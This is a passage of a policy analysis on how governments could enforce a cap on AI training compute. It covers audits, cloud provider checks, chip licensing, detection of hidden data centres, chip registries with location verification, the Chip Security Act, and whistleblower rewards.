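Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to get round it. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is their estimate, not an error rate measured by auditing a company with something to hide. It also depends on the auditors knowing about all the company's compute and agreeing with the company about borderline projects, and Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely.

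At a large developer, 6% is a lot of compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Six percent of that is about $540 million. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, it would buy about 270 million GPU-hours, or some 62,000 H100s running continuously for six months. At half speed, they could perform nearly 5×10²⁶ operations, which is almost 500 times the lowest proposed cap and almost half the highest.

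That calculation gives the worst case, because much of a real 6% error would probably consist of small mistakes scattered over thousands of jobs, and a single run on tens of thousands of chips would be hard to overlook. But a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, with chips working at half speed, would use only about 0.2% of the 270 million hours. An audit with a 6% error could therefore help to enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP if inspectors also examined the largest jobs one by one, but it could not enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

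### Checks by cloud providers

When a developer rents its chips, the provider already holds some of the evidence. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests adapting the banking rule that a business must establish who its clients are before serving them. The government would set a threshold in total operations. Providers would verify the identity of any customer above it, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. A provider can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip.

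Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could probably use billing information and basic technical data to estimate how much compute a job had used and whether it was a large training run. Providers could not verify finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. The proposal would also let providers refuse service to customers who broke the rules.

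Billing records show only the most compute a customer could have used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that, to estimate the actual amount, a provider must allow for the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the customer reached. A provider that assumed 100% would overstate the compute used in most runs, and one that accepted the customer's own figure would let the customer understate it. A customer could also divide its work among several providers so that none of them saw the total. The paper therefore suggests that providers share information, as American banks may do about suspected money laundering. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic that providers could detect customers who split their work to stay below a threshold. Egan and Heim thought that the government would first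 have to explain how providers could share such records without breaking antitrust law.

The United States began to build part of this system with a 2023 executive order that called for providers to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A legislature that adopted a cap would have to put these duties into law and extend them to companies that own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own provider so that it could not escape the rules by labelling its work internal, but a company's reports on itself are a weak check.

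Separate providers also have commercial reasons to be lenient. Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost it an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers had delivered everything, according to Tom's Hardware. Some providers also own shares in their biggest AI customers. A provider that reported such a customer could lose more than any fine for keeping quiet, unless the law made it partly liable for the customer's violation or allowed the government to seize the chips.

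Cloud companies have also resisted outside control over whom they serve. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, Nvidia reportedly told some partners in a financing programme in 2026 that they could lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved, and some of them objected. Nvidia denied pausing the programme. The dispute was commercial, but it suggests that chipmakers have some power to impose conditions on cloud companies and that cloud companies will push back.

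### Limits built into chips

Some engineers would rather have the hardware block illegal runs. Under offline licensing, a chip would need a new digital licence after a set amount of work, and would stop or slow down without one. The regulator could sign the licence and the owner's staff could load it, so the chip would need no internet connection. A hardware FLOP cap would work similarly, using a counter on each chip. The most ambitious version, flexible hardware guarantees, would seal a secure processor in with the AI chip. The processor would check the chip's work and its traffic with other chips against rules that the parties could update.

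Some of this technology already exists. Shavit notes that Nvidia once used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and the newer Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which lets an outsider check claims about a computation without seeing the data. So far, this works only at limited scale and for less sensitive work. Manufacturers could add simple licensing to some existing chips by updating their firmware. Tamper-proof casings, trustworthy counters and processors that control the links between chips would need new designs, so they would not help with chips already in use.

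A limit on each chip does not by itself limit a run, because a developer can add more chips. Suppose each H100 could perform 10²¹ operations before it needed a new licence, which is about 12 days of work at full speed. A thousand of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their first licences, and ten thousand could reach 10²⁵. To keep an owner of 100,000 chips below 10²⁴ by this method alone, the regulator would have to stop each chip after less than three hours, which would also stop the owner's legal work.

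The hardware therefore has to limit how chips work together. A licence could apply to a named run and a fixed number of chips, but the chips would then need a way to identify the run. Another option is to restrict the links between chips. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes the company's own design, which would limit network traffic into each group of GPUs to a level sufficient for inference but too low for efficient frontier training. Network equipment around existing chips could do this. However, the design aims to make training models larger than today's largest very inefficient, while a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also forbid training far smaller ones.

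### Costs, secrets and the auditor's client

The developer would pay for most of this, directly or through its cloud bill. Shavit expected the costs of pausing chips, storing checkpoints and re-running segments to grow in proportion to the compute a developer used. He thought developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. On Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026, those overheads would come to about $90 million and $1.8 billion. Charging everyone the same percentage would be fair to both large and small companies, but an audit also has fixed costs, which would fall more heavily on a company the size of Developer D.

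Companies will also object that inspectors could leak their secrets. A power meter reveals little beyond the type of work. Dean and Larsen's logs reveal far more, since they point to code, datasets and customers' conversations, and anyone who copied them would learn a company's research plans. Even the percentages published in a compute allocation disclosure matter to competitors, as they would show every two weeks how a company splits its compute between training, research and serving customers. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing does not disclose how the company decides that split, according to Tom's Hardware.

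Technical safeguards could reduce this risk. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, the institute behind the strictest cap proposal, describes a secure environment that would examine the evidence and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. Companies would still have to trust whoever built and guarded it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets among the legal risks for companies that agree among themselves to slow down, and warns that such agreements could also break American antitrust law. A statutory cap should carry less antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a law.

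The choice of auditor could undo much of this. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and President Trump encouraged other companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator as part of a voluntary accord. The evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Nobody had settled who would fund them, how much access they would get or who they would report to. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor that reports a violation risks losing that client and putting off others.

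Such an auditor would probably still count the chips correctly, because power bills and purchase records would expose a false total. It could more easily be lenient on matters of judgement, for example by accepting that a large job was safety research, that a block of chips had been idle or that an alarm came from a faulty sensor. Each of these decisions might be defensible on its own, and an outsider would struggle to show that the auditor had made them in the client's favour.

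Leniency of this kind lowers the chance of punishment. A fine can deter Developer D only if the developer faces at least a 60% chance of losing both its gain and its assets. Suppose inspectors sampled enough chips to find 90% of violations, as in Shavit's example. If the auditor dismissed a third of those findings, the chance of punishment would fall to 60%, and any doubt that a court would impose the fine would make the violation profitable.

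The remedy is to stop audited companies from choosing their own auditors. A regulator could fund audits through a levy on all developers above a certain size, assign auditors at random, and send a second team to repeat a random sample of each audit. An auditor that had missed something obvious would lose its future assignments, so leniency would cost it money.

Auditors also depend on what staff are free to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. If a cap relies on auditors, the law should protect employees who answer their questions, since an engineer can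 often quickly explain what a log entry doesn't show.

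## How can undeclared chips and training runs be found?

Logs, spot checks and power meters work only in data centres that the regulator knows about, so a developer could avoid them all by training on undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcing a cap into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They also consider how each task changes as the cap falls and smaller clusters become able to exceed it.

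Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would cost more under a lower cap, but neither fails at any particular cluster size. As a last resort, governments can cut the power to a data centre they know about, or halt production at the few plants that make AI chips. They have no such option for a data centre they don't know about, so the search for hidden chips fails first as the cap is lowered. Even so, the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared pay less attention to finding hidden chips than to monitoring known ones. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search only once, when the cap took effect.

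### Why small sites are hard to see

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes a data centre recognisable from above. The table shows how this equipment changes with the size of the data centre, and how long each site would need to reach three of the proposed caps with its chips working at half speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
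|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |

Ten thousand H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small looks unusual in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 chips would use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips would fit in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

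Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW). An inspector could work through a list of that size, even though the estimate is probably an undercount and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power around the clock. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW would resemble millions of ordinary American businesses. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of the buildings it examined, it would produce at most 13 false leads among the large data centres but 10,000 among a million businesses.

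Photographs from aircraft show more detail than satellite images, but they too show only the outside of a building, and the aircraft need permission to fly over. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can confirm that a building contains a data centre, but somebody must first suspect the building and place the sensors nearby.

The figure of 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, for which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not set a lower limit. Smaller sites might be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

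The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A site at the top of that range could exceed even the highest proposed cap in about eight months. A smaller site would be enough to exceed the lowest cap.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

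A regulator could also start from the number of chips manufactured and work out who has them. Epoch AI has identified the owners of most chips, but it has located only about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Its researchers looked only for large sites that they could confirm from public sources, so a government with legal powers to demand records should find more.

Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and a very high one, since a million H100s at half speed would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days.

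A chip registry, an official record of who holds each AI chip and where, would make this count routine. Manufacturers could enter each chip as it left the factory. Owners would have to report when they acquired, transferred or scrapped one, as in the version Rahman (2026) discusses in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* For chips already in use, the regulator would depend on owners' declarations and on sales records.

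A lower cap requires a more complete registry. If the registry covered 99.9% of today's chips, about 20,000 would be missing. Even if one developer held all of them and each matched an H100, the developer would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP with the chips running at half their peak speed. It could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, the missing chips could let 20 developers each exceed it.

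Evasion of export controls gives some idea of how many chips could go untracked. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. If each performed like an H100, together they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under two months at half their peak speed. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told the news site Transformer that smugglers usually work through shell companies or distributors in countries that can import the chips legally. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. A registry that recorded only the first buyer would miss the later transfers to China.

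### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Regulators therefore need a way to check that a chip is still where the registry puts it. Under the most widely discussed method, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with proof of its identity, using a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

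distance = (speed of light × delay) / 2.

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending it a message. The chip must be within 1,200 kilometres of the server, which rules out China. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 30 milliseconds to reply. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone else answers in its place.

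IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and recommended pairing it with a registry. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. However, Rahman points out that many types of chips already in use lack the firmware it needs, so it won't work on them for as long as they remain useful.

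Signal delay is better suited to export controls than to a compute cap. It can show that a chip has left the country, but its margin of error of several hundred kilometres is too large to distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the next city. It also gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests checking signal delay first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. A video tour costs less than a visit, but the owner could stage it or fake it with AI.

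Chips that stop replying can also be a warning. A single one has probably broken down or lost its connection, but if thousands stopped at once, the authorities would have a reason to visit their last known address. Owners would have to prove to the registry that they had scrapped a chip, because otherwise a developer could report working chips as broken.

Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and use it to send false replies to location checks. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects to location checks in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. It argues that they are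 brittle and untested at scale, and that a mandatory security mechanism could itself give attackers a way in. It compares the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, which only one commercial phone ever used.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring such checks for exports. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip sales to China. The Trump administration had discussed these measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

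On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to put all three in the final text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that inclusion greatly increases their chances, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In early December both chambers still had to pass the final bill before it could become law.

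The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* listed several acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and signal-delay checks. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

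The chip industry's public position on whether chip tracking is practical may differ from what Nvidia has said in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

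On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

The Act would help to enforce a cap mainly by setting a precedent, because it covers exported chips but not chips that stay in the United States. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need 10 more staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people could write regulations and process licence applications, but could not search for hidden data centres.

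The Act also would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to verify its operating licence before connecting. Such a law would be much more useful for a compute cap, because the regulator could refuse a licence to any compatible chip missing from the registry.

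### Purchases, inspections and published models

Buying chips leaves records with sellers, banks, shippers and tax authorities. Rahman compares searching for suspicious purchases to investigating people who split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. A small company would find it hard to explain a $31 million purchase of AI hardware in its accounts. But the same purchase would be about a third of one percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so auditors at a large developer would need to match invoices to individual chips.

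The law can also make other companies check for undeclared chips. Under American export rules, a data centre operator breaks the law if it knowingly buys chips that someone exported without the necessary licence, even if the chips are already abroad. The civil penalty can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater, according to a Greenberg Traurig advisory on Mondaq. A cap could similarly require sellers, landlords and hosting companies to check that chips are in the registry. These companies would usually gain far less from an illegal run than the developer would, so a modest fine could deter them.

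Once records or satellite images point to a building, inspectors can visit at short notice to keep the developer from moving the chips or preparing an innocent explanation for them. Inspectors would need legal authority to enter premises whose owner had declared nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten, who considered only technical feasibility, warn that legal and commercial obstacles may limit enforcement before technical ones do.

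A finished model can also contain evidence of the chips used to train it. Before training starts, software fills the model with random numbers, and the way it arranges them depends on the type of chip. Will Depue found that traces of this arrangement can survive training. According to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*, his method identified the correct hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It also indicated that four Chinese companies had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts, for six recent models.

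Such evidence could show that a developer had used chips missing from its declaration, but not where those chips were, and the developer might have rented them legally in another country. The method also requires the model's weights, which a developer that had broken a cap would be unlikely to publish.

### Training spread over many small sites

Undeclared training is even harder to find if a developer can spread it over many small sites. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a computer model to estimate that such training could exceed existing thresholds, with about $31 million of hardware needed for 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate relies on extrapolation, since the largest published run of this kind used about 4.8×10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth as much. Rahman is less certain of the figures for larger runs.

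Rahman then rated possible countermeasures by judgement, without testing them in practice.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
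| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. A registry works well here because spreading out a run wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips and has more to hide. Limits on internet speed would hinder private developers but also slow everyone else's connections. Monitoring traffic would achieve little, since most of it is encrypted. Most of the measures rate lower against states than against private developers. A government could, for instance, leave its own chips out of a registry it ran. The exceptions are the memory threshold, inspections, and traffic monitoring, which rates very low against both.

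Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would close a gap in existing proposals, such as the 16-H100 limit from Scher and colleagues, which decide whether a cluster must register by its speed alone. Chips with the same speed can have very different amounts of memory, and more memory lets a site train a larger model efficiently. Research workstations and most ordinary servers have far less than 1,280 gigabytes.

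Rahman estimates that this rule would raise the cost of an illegal 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half, to roughly $46 million, and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The extra $15 million would not deter Developer D, which expects to gain $300 million. The extra sites could matter more, because evidence from one may expose the others. If inspectors had an independent 1% chance of finding each site, and finding one was enough to prove the violation, they would have an 18% chance of catching an operation with 20 sites and a 63% chance with 100. The latter is just above the 60% needed to deter D if D would also lose its gain when caught.

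The true chance could be lower, since a developer that hid one site well would probably hide the others the same way. But more sites require more people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of those people could report the operation.

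## Does paying insiders to report violations work?

The people who install undeclared chips and start illegal training runs know about the violation immediately, while satellites and power meters might take months to detect it. A reward gives these people a reason to tell the regulator. How much the reward would deter a developer depends on how many people know about the run, how likely each of them is to report it, and how often a report leads to punishment.

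### The odds that somebody reports

Suppose n people know about a violation and each reports it with probability q, whatever the others do. The secret survives only if all of them stay silent, which has a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person reports is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The 33% and 70% chances that Developer D would be caught come from this formula, with 40 staff. They assume that every report leads to a penalty. If the regulator wins a penalty in only 75% of cases where the report is true, the 70% falls to 53%. Deterring D requires at least a 60% chance of a penalty, so the chance of a report would have to reach 80%.

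| People who know | Chance of a report if q is 1% | Chance of a report if q is 3% | q needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| 40 | 33% | 70% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 87% | 99.8% | 0.8% |

Rewards should therefore work better under a high cap. Exceeding 10²⁷ FLOP within months would take 100,000 chips, and hundreds of builders, engineers and accountants would probably know something about them. A handful of people could look after the thousand chips needed to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

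The formula also assumes that people decide separately, so it overstates the chance that somebody reports. Colleagues share managers, friendships and company stock, so whatever keeps one quiet tends to keep the others quiet. Suppose D's staff have a 3% chance of reporting on average, but D is equally likely to have a loyal team, whose members each have a 0.5% chance, or a disaffected one, whose members each have a 5.5% chance. Somebody would report in 18% of cases with the loyal team and 90% with the disaffected one. The average is 54%, well short of the 70% the formula gives. D also knows better than the regulator which kind of team it has, and a company sure of its staff is the most likely to risk an illegal run.

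A company can also limit who knows about the run by picking its most trusted engineers for it and telling everyone else as little as possible. A technician may know that a hall holds 5,000 chips without knowing what they are used for, and an engineer may believe a manager who says that the company has declared the run. But a small team that cannot ask colleagues for help will work more slowly.

### The American model

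Most proposals copy a programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American financial markets. A person whose information leads to a successful case receives between 10% and 30% of the penalty. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes one of the largest cases, in which the brokerage Merrill Lynch had used billions of dollars of its customers' money for its own trading. Insiders told the SEC, and Merrill paid $415 million in 2016. In 2018 the SEC awarded three whistleblowers $83 million, or 20% of that.

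The SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. Grunewald infers from the limits on award size that they had helped bring in $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, count more than 444 recipients, an average of roughly $5 million each.

Very few tips lead to an award. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. This ratio is only a rough guide, because cases take years and most of the 47 had probably come forward earlier. Critics say the SEC's whistleblower office is badly understaffed. It has 30 to 50 employees, or 500 to 830 tips a year for each. A compute cap would bind far fewer companies than securities law does, so its regulator should receive fewer tips, but it would need staff who could tell an illegal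 training run from a legal one.

An older American law, the False Claims Act of 1863, lets a private person sue someone who has defrauded the government and keep part of the proceeds, which is called a qui tam suit. Grunewald reports that these suits brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under the Act in 2022. Luskin reports a smaller share over a longer period in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, where whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70% of civil fraud recoveries between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion.

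These sums are good evidence that insiders bring the government cases it would otherwise miss. They are weaker evidence that rewards deter violations, which is what a compute cap needs, because they reflect only the violations that were discovered. Large recoveries every year could even mean that fraud remains common. Grunewald calls the SEC programme's effect on law-breaking "understudied", but the existing research suggests that it has reduced false financial reporting, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programmes.

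It is also unclear how far that research carries over. Listed companies must publish audited accounts every year, so an investigator can look for signs of fraud that nobody reported. There is no comparable public record of training runs. Fraud also tends to last long enough that even a late report can stop some of it. In the cases Beri and Baker studied where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically went on for about three years. An illegal training run might finish within a few weeks, before a late report could stop it.

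### Who reports, and what it costs them

To learn what motivates insiders to speak out, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic papers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

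Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third bore a grudge. Money partly motivated 27%. That figure probably understates what rewards can do, since only four whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, may have acted purely for money. At least 90% were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives, and between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing.

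Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the sample suffered retaliation, 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. The ranges reflect cases where the sources were unclear. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half the sample and helped the careers of between 17% and 30%. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It is small and contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. The 13% who sought anonymity probably understate the usual share, because anonymous informants seldom become famous. Above all, the sample leaves out everyone who knew about wrongdoing and said nothing. Because q is the share of people who report among all those who know, it cannot be estimated from whistleblowers alone, however large the sample. The 1% and 3% used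 for Developer D are therefore only illustrations.

The moral motive to report could be weaker or stronger for a compute cap than for fraud. Stealing from customers is plainly wrong, while an engineer might think a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was pointless and feel no guilt about exceeding it. But the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement evidently want some restraint to be possible, and some of them might report a colleague who broke the rules.

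Insiders who report violations would have a lot to lose. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company or else give up their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Shares make up much of the pay at leading AI companies, and staff can often sell them only when the company arranges a sale, so an employer can punish someone without dismissing them.

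Confidentiality agreements also discourage employees from reporting, even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. The SEC made it an offence for a company to impose a silencing agreement, even if it never stops anyone from reporting. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

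Anonymity would help, but less in a small team. If only 40 people know about a run, their employer can narrow down the source quickly. Of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it.

### How large a reward should be

In a 2016 model that Beri and Baker summarise, the economist Givati found that the best reward increases with the violator's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower personally stands to lose by reporting. Both are high in AI. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying more than the 10% to 30% of penalties that the SEC pays, unless the penalties are large enough to make that share generous.

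Developer D illustrates both effects. Assume that a court could collect all of D's $200 million in assets, that 75% of true reports succeed, and that reporting costs an employee $2 million, about what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A 10% award would be $20 million, or $15 million on average after allowing for the chance of failure, so an employee would expect to gain $13 million by reporting.

To buy its staff's silence, D would have to offer at least $13 million to each of the 40 people who could claim the award. That would total $520 million, and D stands to gain only $300 million from the run. If just ten people knew, D could buy their silence for $130 million and still profit. A 30% award would raise the cost of silencing those ten to $430 million. The reward has to be larger when the violator has more to gain, because it can pay more for silence, and when employees have more to lose by reporting,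 because they need less persuading to stay quiet.

An award set as a percentage of the penalty gives insiders little reason to report when the penalty is small. If a legislature added a cap to California's SB 53 and kept its maximum penalty of $1 million, a 30% award would be at most $300,000, too little to justify risking $2 million in shares. Awards are also limited when a company cannot pay its full penalty. If a court fined D $606 million but could collect only $200 million, a 30% award based on the amount collected would be at most $60 million.

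Employees who own stock can also lose more by reporting than they gain. If nobody reported, D would end up with $500 million, made up of its $200 million in assets and a $300 million gain. An employee who owned more than 4% of D would lose more from the collapse of the shares than a 10% award would pay. With a 30% award, the threshold would be 12%. Few engineers own that much, but founders often do, and they are the people most likely to know all the facts.

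Beri and Baker would also keep awards below the penalty, because a larger award would let the violator and the informer profit by working together. They warn that companies might use a very generous scheme as a reason to resist audits, and suggest that governments could introduce rewards gradually.

### False tips, lost goodwill and delay

Large rewards will attract people with nothing to report. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters much less than how often they lead to punishment. Companies would gain little by obeying if they expected to be punished anyway. Suppose D faced a 10% chance of losing its $200 million even if it kept to the cap. The chance of punishment needed to deter it would rise modestly, from 60% to 64%. A developer with good records could disprove most false claims about a declared data centre. False claims about undeclared sites would be harder to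 dismiss, because someone would have to inspect the location.

The SEC makes whistleblowers swear that their information is true and bans people who file frivolous reports. Grunewald also considers the risk that an employee causes a violation in order to report it, but knows of no such case under a comparable programme. The risk deserves some thought under a compute cap, because one engineer at a large company might be able to start an oversized job without a manager's approval. A legislature could deny awards to anyone who planned the violation, but it would need to word this narrowly, because the people who know most about an illegal run will usually have worked on it.

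If insiders mostly report violations because they think it right, rewards might also weaken that motive by making reporting look mercenary to them and their colleagues. In a 2023 review that Beri and Baker cite, Wallmeier found that rewards make people more likely to report, but that experiments conflict on whether rewards weaken moral motives. Experiments are also an imperfect guide to a decision that might end someone's career. Better evidence comes from a study by Kesselheim and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people who had reported drug companies under the False Claims Act. They were entitled to 15% to 25% of what the government recovered, but still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. This evidence is limited too, because people seldom tell an interviewer that they reported for the money.

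Crowding out would also have to be severe for rewards to reduce reporting. Suppose 2% of D's staff would report from conscience alone. If a reward put off half of them but attracted another 2% who wanted the money, q would still rise from 2% to 3%, and the chance of a report from 55% to 70%.

The third objection is the most serious for a compute cap. If the fine grows with the size of the run, so does the award. An insider might therefore wait to report, and D could finish the model in the meantime.

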